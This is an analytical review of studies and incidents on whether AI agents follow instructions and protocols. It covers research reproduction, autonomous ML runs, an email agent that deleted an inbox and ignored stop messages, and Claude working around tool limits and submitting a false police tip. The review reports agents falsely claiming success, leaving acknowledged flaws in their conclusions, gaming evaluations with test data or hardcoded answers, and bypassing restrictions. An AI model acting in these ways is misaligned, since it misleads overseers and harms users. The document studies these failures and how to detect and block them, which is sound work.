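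An agent could also pass by looking up the answers, so the other two checks examine how it got the result. A language model reads the claims and the report to decide whether the evidence supports them, and a program searches the code for the essential parts of the method.

The published pseudocode does less than the paper describes. Its numerical check only confirms that the results file has an entry for each dataset and for the method, without comparing any values. Its code check looks for the names of the required parts in a single file, although the paper describes comparing the program's whole structure. The actual software may do more.

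Across 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine-learning papers, 13 runs were clean and 17 had at least one of five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations |
| Silent protocol change | 6 | It trained a text summariser from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained model |
| Missing core method or comparison | 5 | It tested a language model on tasks of its own choice instead of the paper's |
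| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | A shallower network beat the full one on limited data |
| Misnamed results | 2 | The results file used "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

By the researchers' count, 93% of runs executed robustly, so a test of whether the software worked would have missed most of these failures.

The five kinds differ greatly in what they show about whether agents follow instructions. A misnamed result is a clerical error. A reversed conclusion may be a correct finding about a small experiment, and the mistake would be to present it as a refutation of the original paper. In the summariser case, according to Yu and colleagues, the pretrained model failed to download, so the agent couldn't do that step as written. It could have stopped and reported the problem, but it trained the model from scratch on only 50,000 samples and still compared it with others, which made the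 comparison invalid.

In the worst case, the agent had to test a learning algorithm on simulated robots with continuous movements. All nine runs crashed, possibly for reasons beyond the agent's control. In its report, the agent still falsely claimed success on continuous control, based on a simpler task that involves balancing a pole by pushing a cart left or right.

The counts are unreliable. The system sorts failures by searching the verification results for phrases such as "from scratch", "baseline outperform" and "time budget". An agent that openly reported training from scratch could trigger the same match as one that concealed it, so the six "silent" changes may include some that the agents disclosed. The paper also contradicts itself on individual runs. It gives conflicting accounts of what went wrong in a test of retrieval-augmented generation (answering questions using retrieved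 documents), and it lists another run both as an example of misnamed results and as clean.

Some of the changes may even have been permitted. The one contract that Yu and colleagues print in full allows smaller batches and fewer passes through the data, because the agent had only a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The study covers 30 runs, classified by the researchers' own system, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does. Still, more than half of the runs went wrong even though the agents had a contract and a staged workflow, so writing the constraints down more formally didn't solve the problem.

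### Flaws that agents found and left in

The robot study comes from a much larger diagnostic study, in which Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks drawn from published research, for 800 trajectories. Each task described the state of a field and an unresolved question but gave no method. The agents had to plan, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it themselves.

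This study is indirect evidence about following a supplied protocol, but it shows what agents do with a plan and a review they wrote themselves. In 72.1% of the analyses, the code differed fundamentally from the method the agent claimed to use. In 82.5%, the agent identified a serious flaw during its review and then delivered the conclusion unchanged.

One agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could predict a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely trained. It explained about 8% of the variation in the data (*R*² = 0.076), and the agent itself noted that more than 60% is typical. In its review, the agent wrote that the neural network baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "therefore uninterpretable", but the 22.4% figure remained in the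 opening of the abstract.

The agent understood the problem, so oversight doesn't explain its failure to fix it. It may have lacked the time or computing budget to retrain the network, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that limited budgets may have contributed to some failures. But a limited budget can't explain why the agent left the abstract unchanged, since deleting a sentence takes almost no time or computation.

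The agent had also met the final stage's requirement by writing a review. An instruction to "review the report before submitting it" doesn't specify what to do if the review finds a flaw. A protocol could require the agent to fix each serious flaw or withdraw the claim that depends on it. Fei and colleagues suggest that the harness could block submission until the agent does so, but they didn't test this.

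Some tasks prescribed part of the method. One required the agent to learn the solution of an equation from examples. The agent instead found the exact solution in the task's documentation and submitted a program that computed it, without reading the training data. Its answers were almost perfect, but it had disregarded the task's only instruction about method. There is no evidence that it was unable to train a model.

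In another task, the agent had to search for the best design for correcting errors in a quantum computer. As submitted, its program returned a stored design and ran the search only if the user switched it on. This case is harder to judge because the agent had probably found the design by a real search in an earlier session, and comments in the code explained the arrangement.

The study's percentages are less reliable than its individual cases. A model judge checked each trajectory for 45 failure patterns and found 12,712 instances, about 16 per trajectory. The judge had to cover every stage of the research in detail, and an automatic checker sent back analyses that were too thin, which may have encouraged it to find fault. On 50 trajectories that experts also labelled, the judge agreed with them fairly well (kappa 0.75), and the experts had also found about 85% of the patterns it reported.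 But the researchers don't give the agreement for each pattern, and they are less certain about the group that includes uncorrected flaws than about the rest. The true figure could be well below 82.5%, though it could still be high enough to be alarming.

### A ban on test data

A rule against looking at the test data is a good test of whether agents follow instructions, because breaking it usually raises their score. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave four agents this rule and then checked their trajectories for violations. Each agent had 12 hours and eight H200 processors to improve the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks.

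The instructions prohibited the agent from cheating or accessing test data. They required it to verify its ideas on training or validation data and to keep designing, running and analysing experiments until time ran out. After every round, it had to save its best model and update its logs and a summary of what it had tried.

An auditing agent then read each full session log and compared it with the code. It looked for leaked test data, altered evaluation scripts and fabricated results, and for signs of intent, such as reasoning about how to exploit the metric. It found no misconduct in any of the 80 runs.

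In an earlier pilot, by contrast, agents gamed the evaluation severely on five of 12 tasks. They reported results on a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose settings, changed the metric or wrote the answers directly into the program. These agents worked with the original research code and data as released, often without clear metrics or fixed data splits. For the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues cleaned up the code, removed the test data from the agent's environment and gave the final scoring to a separate agent.

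The clean audit therefore doesn't show that the agents obeyed the ban. They couldn't open the test data, just as the agent in Karpathy's loop couldn't exceed its five-minute limit. To test obedience, the researchers would have had to leave the data within reach and compare runs with and without the written rule. Removing the data is better than a rule for someone who only needs a trustworthy result. The agents could still have misreported their own experiments, but the auditor found no misreporting either.

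The other instructions are a better test because the harness didn't enforce them. Gemini 3.1 Pro left a usable saved model on its first attempt in only 13 of the 20 benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues had to repeat the 12-hour run once for four benchmarks, twice for two and four times for one. In total, 12 of the 32 runs failed to produce the one file that the final evaluation needed. Saving a file is easy and nothing in the task conflicts with it, so this is about as clear a case of neglect as these studies contain, although the model is no longer current.

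GPT-5.4 in Codex departed from the instructions less obviously. The instructions called for repeated rounds of design, experiment and analysis. GPT-5.4 typically spent the first hour or less writing one long script that ran more than a hundred experiments, then waited for the script to finish without analysing any results along the way. These runs rightly passed an audit for misconduct but might have failed one for adherence to the method.

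Zhong and colleagues also gave two of the agents three written skills, on finding research ideas, managing experiments and reviewing progress every hour. The average improvement over the published models nearly doubled, from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex. However, the researchers designed the skills after studying failures on the same benchmarks, and results can vary a lot between runs. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.6 under the same conditions improved the model by 29% to 65% on the benchmark with the largest gain without skills. The scores also don't show how closely the agents followed the skills.

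### How far to trust the graders

In *Automating ML for Science*, models from three companies each audited the five pilot runs with known cheating, and all of them caught it every time. Human reviewers also agreed with the verdict in all 15 audit reports they sampled from the main experiment. But the known cases were severe, and Zhong and colleagues warn that auditors could miss subtler misconduct, such as a self-serving reading of the task.

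A judge seems to find many more of an agent's failures when it has access to the agent's files. When Fei and colleagues gave a model only the transcript and asked for a verdict in a single call, it found 63.5% of the failure patterns that experts had identified. A judge that could open the files and run the code found 80.7%.

The judge in *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra, had such access, and the finding that 114 papers failed on integrity depends on it. The judge graded every submission four times, and a condition counted as met only if the judge found it met at least three times. A two-two split therefore counted as not met, which makes the test slightly harsher.

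Lee and colleagues compared the judge with the scientists who wrote the original papers. Each scientist read three anonymous follow-ups to their own paper. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper achieved its goal. It agreed with about 80% of the major weaknesses they raised as reviewers, and with about 69% of their points on scientific quality, counting only criticisms that the grading conditions covered.

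This is encouraging, but it leaves the integrity verdicts largely untested. None of the three questions asked whether the paper matched its logs. The comparison also started from the scientists' criticisms, so it could reveal faults the judge had missed but not cases where the judge had faulted sound work. If the judge often faults sound work, fewer than 114 papers are dishonest.

The judge was fairly consistent. In a test on 52 submissions, it gave the same overall verdict on integrity all four times for 86.5% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, tried as an alternative judge, did so for 69.2%, though it was slightly more consistent on individual conditions. A single changed answer can reverse a strict verdict, so the effect of a disagreement depends on whether it falls on a paper that would otherwise pass.

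GPT-6 Astra was also the highest-scoring agent, and a model may be lenient towards work that resembles its own. The consistency test doesn't check for this, so Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than it looks. The other six agents' failures are easier to believe, since their papers broke so many conditions that a few wrong verdicts wouldn't change the outcome. Lee and colleagues have published the trajectories, so other researchers can check the verdicts against them by hand.

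## Case reports from multi-day research runs and agents in use

The agents in *Into the Unknown* took about 14 hours per paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. In their method, which they call a *shadow evaluation*, an agent works on the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors then review the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

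In the Personas run, the question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In the TabPFN run, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when the model became less accurate on new data, before anyone had the correct answers.

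For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had a virtual machine, open internet access, $3,000 of API credit for its own model calls and separate credit for graphics processors. It could delegate work to *subagents*, which are separate model sessions with their own contexts, and could check its spending and remaining time at any time. The original deadline was five days, but the researchers added a sixth after both agents submitted drafts that their own reviews rated a "Weak Reject".

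The human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or synthetic data and to conclusions that went far beyond the evidence. These scores are weak evidence of whether the agents followed their instructions. The logs and finished papers are more useful for judging that, since the agents also had written rules on exploration, outside reviews and length.

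### Three rules and what happened to them

In pilot runs, agents committed to an approach too early, so Kirgis and colleagues barred the agent from writing the paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. A quick test of the first gave some positive results, and the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after about five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than it had planned.

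It isn't clear that either agent broke the rule as written, though Kirgis and colleagues count this as ignoring it. The gate applied to writing, so an agent could choose its method at hour five, run experiments until hour 48 and still comply. A subagent could also lift the gate early, and Kirgis and colleagues don't report whether one did. The 36 to 48 hours came from the agent's own plan. The agents did defeat the rule's purpose, which was to make them test several ideas properly before choosing one. A rule that required a real attempt at each of three methods would have been easier to audit, and the Personas agent would have broken it.

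One of the two agents committed a clearer breach by skipping the review from refine.ink. The instructions called for reviews from three outside AI tools, of which refine.ink was the strongest. The other two were free, and each agent had one prepaid credit, worth $60, for refine.ink. Using the credit required no scientific judgement and none of the agent's own budget.

Neither agent avoided criticism in general. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports. They mostly responded to serious objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An instruction to get reviews doesn't specify how to respond to a bad one. The self-reviews that Fei and colleagues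 studied had the same weakness, though these agents at least changed the text to match the criticism.

The length limit was the least open to interpretation, yet both papers ran onto a tenth page. NeurIPS, the conference they were written for, allows nine pages and can reject a longer paper without review. Both abstracts were also over their length limit. The researchers had asked for a late rewrite in plainer language, which may have added text, but the agents typeset the papers themselves and could have counted the pages afterwards.

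Kirgis and colleagues also encouraged the agents to use up their budgets. Both agents spent less than half of their API credit, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, and someone had to prompt it to continue each time, according to a note on the leaderboard.

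### What the agents did as they should

The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed, and found no significant *reward hacking*, which here means hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Both agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the results contradicted them. When a replication in the TabPFN run seemed to overturn the agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The agents supplied code for every result, with a single script to reproduce them all. The human reviewer who gave the TabPFN paper the lowest possible score still called its honesty "commendable".

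The main agent in each run had instructions to double-check its subagents' work. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent had caught all five before the final draft. In *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, about half the papers claimed work that the agent hadn't done. The two studies used different tasks, harnesses and graders, so the difference may have little to do with the agents' honesty. Agents in the shadow evaluation were also told that reviewers would grade them by conference standards, which may have made them more careful.

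Oddly, the same agents followed a demanding instruction to verify results but broke an easy one about page length. This may be because they needed to check subagents' work many times during the run, whereas the page limit mattered mainly at the end and the paid review only once. Gamage's experiment with formatting rules suggested something similar, since models kept meeting requirements they had met in every earlier response. This explanation is only a guess, because there were so few rules and runs.

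Some of the study's collaborators argued that settling early on a negative finding was itself similar to reward hacking, a term that Kirgis and colleagues reserve for deception. The task required a paper and gave the agent no option to report failure. A negative result was probably the most honest paper the agent could write by then, but it had reached that position by rejecting its better ideas on thin evidence.

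### Does instruction drift explain the breaches?

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the broken rules to *instruction drift*, in which agents increasingly neglect explicit instructions as a run goes on. The agents acknowledged the rules early but later ignored them, which the researchers blame on information lost during compaction.

This explanation fits the page limit, which became relevant days after the agent first read it. It fits the exploration rule less well, because the Personas agent stopped exploring about five hours into a six-day run. A busy agent can fill its context window in that time, so it may already have lost the rule, but it may also have had a promising result and seen no reason to try anything else.

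A bug in OpenClaw provided a rough test of whether lost context caused the breaches. The bug kept crashing the session, so the researchers modified OpenClaw to start a new session after each crash and direct the agent back to its project files. The agent lost its accumulated context 14 times this way in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. If lost context caused the breaches, the TabPFN run should have had more of them. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference between the runs in the kinds of failure or in the quality of the papers.

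That is weak evidence against instruction drift. The study had only one main run per question, and five resets may be enough to lose a rule. A reset might even help if it makes the agent reread a file that contains the rules.

The researchers also repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Nearly all the instructions were in one file that the agent read on every turn, so compaction could not remove them for long. An outer loop restarted the agent if it stopped with budget left, and gave it a fresh review of its paper each time. The agent again wrote a weak paper, with experiments too small to support its conclusions, no new contribution, badly formatted figures and no appendices.

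Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the rerun reproduced nearly all the failures they had identified. But as the table shows, they don't report whether the rerun broke the three rules.

| Instruction | Two main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 | Rerun, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No writing for 48 hours unless a subagent allows it | Both settled on a finding far earlier than planned | Breach not reported; spent most of its time on different hypotheses |
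| Use the paid review | One of two did | Not reported |
| Keep to nine pages | Neither did | Not reported |
| Use the available budget | Less than half of the API credit spent | All API credit spent in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left |

In the rerun, the agent managed its budget badly, but it seems to have explored for too long rather than stopped early. It kept trying hypotheses until it had spent most of its money, and only then started to scale up a candidate solution. It had a few hundred dollars left for writing.

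The rerun is therefore good evidence that keeping the instructions in view doesn't make an agent a capable researcher, but it provides no evidence on whether doing so would have prevented the breaches. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had kept to nine pages, the reason could have been the file, the outer loop or the different model, because the researchers changed all three at once.

Anyone with the logs of the raw model calls can check directly whether the page limit was still in the prompt when the agent produced its final draft. This would show whether the agent neglected a rule it could still read or the harness had lost the rule. The term "instruction drift" covers both faults, though they need different remedies. Kirgis and colleagues don't report this comparison.

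### How far to trust the study

The study consists of five runs: two pilots without reasoning, the two main runs and the rerun. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design and the interpretation of the logs. In their essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they want researchers with opposing views on the core team in future.

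These caveats matter less for findings that can be counted, such as a tenth page or an unused credit, than for those the reader has to judge, such as whether an agent gave up on an idea too soon. A reader who expected agents to lack judgement might conclude more often that they gave up too soon. The favourable findings are less open to this suspicion. Before the runs, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected an agent to report its results selectively, but the logs contained no sign of it.

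More reasoning helped. The pilot agents without it skimmed the literature and returned unreadable papers within a few days. Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models may keep to a page limit more reliably, but nobody has repeated the study with them.

### An email agent that lost its instruction

An incident from February 2026 fits the idea of a lost instruction much better. Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails without her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and, she wrote on X, had to run to the computer hosting it. Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted her entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds.

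Yue, whom the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, says the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. Her account is plausible, since she had typed the rule as part of a request, but confirming it would require the agent's full context before and after compaction.

The same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox, but that test couldn't have revealed this fault if the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A researcher takes the same risk by testing a screening protocol on 20 abstracts and then giving the agent 3,000. The small test shows that the agent understands the rules, but not whether the rules will still be in its context at abstract 2,000.

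Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. Screenshots show Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent continued to issue commands. These messages were new, so an earlier summary can't have removed them. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current task, or the model may have received them and carried on. In either case, a stop message is of little use. A researcher can test beforehand, with harmless commands, whether one works.

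According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for her approval. Because her question restated the rule, the agent's answer could not show whether the rule had been missing from its context when it deleted the emails.

### Restrictions that Claude worked around

An agent can also bypass a restriction it has only just encountered. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes cases from the company's own tests and everyday work. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and reached data that required an access token or a fee. It also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

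In Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, Anthropic says most of the cases are forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Forgetting probably doesn't explain this behaviour. An agent that shortens a web address to get it past the fetch tool is responding to the limit, so reminding it of the limit would add nothing.

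The URL case also shows that enforcement by the harness can fail. Limits built into a tool are stronger than a sentence in a prompt, but Claude still found a way around the fetch tool's limits. A research agent might similarly get around a block on a dataset by finding a copy on another site. A protocol that bars the dataset itself, and not only its address, would at least make clear that the copy is forbidden too.

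In the case that attracted the most attention, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it came to a page about an unsolved murder and used the Philadelphia police's tip form to report that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

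Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions for this task barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". It is debatable whether a false murder tip counts as destructive, and Anthropic's wording suggests that it sees a gap in the instructions. An audit against the written rules might have passed this run. Whoever wrote the rules had evidently considered the harm a form could do to the website or the company, but not that a form could reach a detective.

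In another case, according to Fortune, the model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Instructions to stop just before the last step may be hard to follow, because the rest of the task leads towards that step. Yue's instruction to suggest deletions and wait was of this kind, and so is a research protocol that tells the agent to prepare an analysis but not to open the test data until someone approves the plan.

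Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the monitoring blocked every case in the report, but a test on known cases can't show how well the monitoring will catch new ones.

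### From cases to rates

Case reports are good at showing how failures happen. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026) argues the same of long, realistic tests with few runs, in which people read the logs instead of relying on an automatic score. A benchmark might record only that an agent failed, even if the cause was a CAPTCHA on a website. Someone who reads the log can see the cause and can also notice things that no grader was checking for, such as one of the agents in the shadow evaluation committing an access token (a kind of password) to its code repository.

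A single case can also refute a general claim. The case of Yue's inbox is enough to show that weeks of successful trials on a small task don't guarantee that a rule will hold on a large one.

Estimating how often agents break a rule takes many more than two runs. One of the two main agents in the shadow evaluation skipped the paid review. Even if those two runs were a random sample of all such runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of skipping it would be about 1% to 99%. Both agents exceeded the page limit, which is compatible with any rate above about 16%. Finding no reward hacking in two runs is compatible with a rate as high as 84%.

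The incidents from everyday use aren't a random sample. Yue's case became news because it went wrong and because of her job, while people whose agents kept their instructions through compaction had no incident to post about. Anthropic searched its transcripts systematically, starting with cybersecurity tests in July, then extending the search to other runs with possible internet access. But Rijo points out that Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected.

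Anthropic can supply a rate more easily than most because it has the transcripts and is still reviewing them. The total number of runs would not be enough, since Claude probably never encountered a restriction in many of them. Anthropic would also have to count the runs in which Claude encountered a restriction and stopped.

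## Tests of ways to improve adherence

Some remedies change only what the agent reads, for example by repeating the plan every five steps, telling the agent to open a skill, or stating which source takes precedence. Others use software to enforce or run part of the procedure. A server can hold back each step until the agent has reported on the previous one, a program can run the fixed parts of a method, and a check can block a forbidden action. Researchers have also tried supervising agents with another agent and training models on runs that followed a procedure. Nearly all of these tests use customer service or office work, where the right steps are easier to write down than in research.

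### Showing one step at a time

An agent with the whole procedure in its prompt can skip to the end, and showing it only the current step makes this harder. *One Step at a Time* compared the two approaches on 13 business domains from SOP-Bench, with four open-weight models and 15,475 runs. Either the prompt contained the whole procedure, or a server gave the agent one step and waited for a report on it before giving the next. The wording was the same in both conditions and named the exact tool for each step.

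Showing agents one step at a time raised adherence from 76% to 95% for Ministral 3 8B, the smallest model, and from 95% to 99% for Kimi K2.5, the strongest. Adherence rose from 86% to 97% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 92% to 99% for GLM 5.

These figures depend on a loose definition of adherence. A run counted if the agent called at least half of the expected tools, in any order and with any inputs. Repeated calls to a tool counted once, so an agent that ran one seed instead of five would score the same. When the researchers required every expected tool, showing one step at a time lowered adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They don't rely on the strict figures either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each task needs, and which condition scores higher depends on how the list is reconstructed.

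There is better evidence that the server stopped agents from answering without doing the work. In a procedure for verifying a business's identity, agents that had the whole procedure in the prompt often reached the correct answer after skipping most of the prescribed checks. Such runs produced 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model. When agents received one step at a time, the share was 0% to 8%.

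The three larger models were 2.5 to 4.7 points less accurate when given one step at a time. The researchers attribute the largest losses to procedures with many branches, where an agent has to look ahead to choose the right branch. An agent given the five-seed protocol one step at a time might likewise design an experiment that is too large to run five times, because it doesn't yet know about the five seeds.

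Runs with the server also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the harness sent the growing conversation again at every step. Prompt caching, which stores the repeated text, would reduce the cost.

Splitting a procedure into steps also requires care. In a pilot, one customer service procedure had the agent consider escalating a case before considering whether it was already resolved. An agent that sees the whole text can sometimes make up for this mistake, but an agent that sees only one step at a time can't. The records of each step made the fault easy to find, and a model corrected the order within a minute. The researchers had no comparable way to debug the other condition, and they found these faults on the same tasks they later used for the results, which may have favoured the server.

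*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller that also chooses the branch. Its benchmark, JourneyBench, represents each customer-support procedure as a graph. Each point in the graph contains one task's instructions, tools, and conditions for moving on. After every tool call, the controller reads the result, applies the conditions, and replaces the agent's instructions and tools with those for the next task. For example, an agent that is still verifying a loan applicant's identity can't approve the loan, because it doesn't have the approval tool yet.

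The scoring was much stricter than in the other study. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, unnecessary or out of order. Otherwise, its score was the share of inputs that were correct. The table gives average scores over 703 conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Whole procedure in the prompt | Controller shows the current task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
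| GPT-4o mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

The controller barely changed GPT-4o's score when the customer supplied all the necessary information and every tool worked (0.871 without it, 0.873 with it). It raised the score from 0.511 to 0.857 when a tool failed, and from 0.309 to 0.530 when the customer left out necessary information. In those two cases the agent should have stopped, but agents given the whole procedure often carried on. The research agent that trained a summariser from scratch made the same mistake.

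All four models are old, and current ones may stop more reliably without help. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which runs this kind of controller in its clients' call centres and so benefits from a favourable result.

### Turning the procedure into a program

In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) rewrote procedures as programs for the model to follow. They tested this on SOPBench, a different benchmark from SOP-Bench. In SOPBench, an agent serves customers of a bank, hotel, clinic or similar organisation, and must carry out requests that the rules allow and refuse the rest.

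A *compiler* is software that translates instructions from one form into another. This one turns each rule into a short subroutine that states the rule, explains how to verify it, and requires an answer with evidence from a tool's output. Each type of request has a main function that calls the subroutines in order. For a credit card application, the function collects the applicant's details and calls the subroutine that checks whether the username exists. It submits the application if the username exists and refuses if it doesn't.

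A second piece of software keeps a stack of active steps. When the main function calls a subroutine, the software puts the subroutine on top of the stack and shows the model only that subroutine. After the model answers, the software removes the subroutine and shows the main function again, with the answer filled in and the next line ready. The model therefore sees about 570 characters of the procedure at a time instead of about 10,000. It can still take any action, but the log records any departure from the program.

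DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 70.4% of 125 bank tasks with the original text, 86.4% with the whole program in its prompt, and 92.8% when it saw only the active step. Most of the improvement was in refusals. The model correctly refused 68.6% of the 86 forbidden requests with the original text and all of them with the stack.

The program's gain over the original text didn't depend on writing the rules as code. When the researchers rewrote the program's content as ordinary prose, the model passed 88.0%. When they left the original text alone and added the verification instructions at the end, it passed only 76.8%. A capable model seems to benefit from having each rule next to the way to verify it, in the order it will need them. The author of a research protocol can easily do this by following "run every experiment with five seeds" with "before writing up, list the log files and confirm that they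 show five different seeds".

The gain from the stack depended on the model. The researchers ran the same tasks with the whole program and with the stack, which shows only the active step, then counted the tasks that a model passed in just one condition. Over seven domains and about 820 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 58 tasks only with the stack and 19 only with the whole program. Qwen3.7-Plus passed 75 only with the stack and 31 only with the whole program. The stack raised the pass rate of both models by about five percentage points.

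Weaker models did much worse with the stack. Across six domains, Qwen2.5-7B passed 237 tasks with the whole program that it failed with the stack, and passed 59 with the stack that it failed with the whole program. GPT-4o mini's pass rate on the bank tasks fell from 75.2% to 48.8%, partly because it kept checking rules after completing the request. A method that helps one agent can harm another, so researchers should test it on the model they plan to use.

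Hiding the rest of the program may not be necessary. In another condition, DeepSeek V4 Flash saw the active step first and the whole program below it. It passed 91.0% of tasks, compared with 88.2% when it saw only the program and 92.9% when it saw only the active step. Putting the active step first therefore gave more than half of the benefit while still letting the agent look ahead.

The stack roughly doubled the prompt tokens per bank task, from about 86,000 to 169,000. The labour it requires is harder to judge, because the compiler needs machine-readable rules, which SOPBench supplies but a research protocol doesn't. For an industrial procedure without such rules, people had to write the program of 13 functions and 87 steps by hand.

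*SIGIL* starts from ordinary prose and uses code for more of the work. A language model extracts a skill's requirements and arranges them as a graph of operations, which fixed rules translate into a program. The program runs the procedure and calls a model only where the skill requires interpretation or leaves a subtask open. With a skill on patient privacy, for example, the model determines whether a text contains health information. The program looks up whether an outside company has signed the required agreement and blocks the transfer if it hasn't.

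The researchers measured the share of applicable mandates that each run satisfied. If two required steps happened in the wrong order, both could count as failures. The tests used 11 skills for regulatory, clinical and laboratory work, with three tasks per skill and three runs per task. Agents that read the original skill satisfied an average of 26.2% to 54.0% of the mandates, depending on the model. With programs that Claude Opus 5 had compiled, all four models satisfied 100%, including the small Llama-3.1-8B.

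Improving the wording of the skills helped far less. An automatic method revised them over 45 trials, using feedback on each requirement, and raised GPT-4o's score from 32.6% to 37.2%.

The perfect scores may be too high. About 16% of the mandates were not part of the program's structure and remained only as instructions to the model, which is where lapses usually occur. GPT-5 judged every run and could read the program as evidence, so it may have been lenient. The improvement is probably too large for leniency to explain, but people would need to check a sample of the verdicts before relying on the 100% figure.

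Taking over the procedure reduced total token use, not counting compilation, by 21% to 45% for three of the four models, because each call contained only the material for one operation. Llama-3.1-8B used 2.13 times as many tokens as before, because it now completed steps that it had previously skipped.

The main new risk is a mistake in compilation. GPT-5.6 Sol left out 2.5% of the mandates when it compiled the skills, so the resulting programs can't enforce them. Someone who knows the protocol should therefore check the program against it initially and after every revision.

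If a program launches the runs for all five seeds, that part of the protocol is certain to be followed, whereas ABE-Ralph's contracts left the agent to carry out the requirements. A program can also call the model once for each of the three approaches, but it can't make the model try hard at all three.

### Checks that block an action

A check can block only forbidden actions and otherwise leave the agent free to choose how it works. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four such checks to the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request without reporting an error, even a cancellation that the policy forbids. Before each change to the database, a short program compared the request with the policy and the current records. If the request broke a rule, the program blocked it and sent the agent the reason.

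The success rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger set of new runs showed almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result is less certain because it comes from a single smaller test. The checks produce their results without extra model calls, so they cost almost nothing to run. The work is in writing each rule as code, which is possible only if the records contain everything needed to apply the rule.

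Nearly all the gain came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it intervened. Another check had a precision of 5%, so most of the actions it blocked were presumably legitimate. Anyone who adds a check should test it on permitted actions as well as forbidden ones.

Blocking an agent's wrong action doesn't ensure that it then takes the right one. On the tasks where a check intervened, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so it still failed about two-thirds of them. But for a rule such as the ban on opening test data, stopping the violation is very useful even if the agent never finishes the task.

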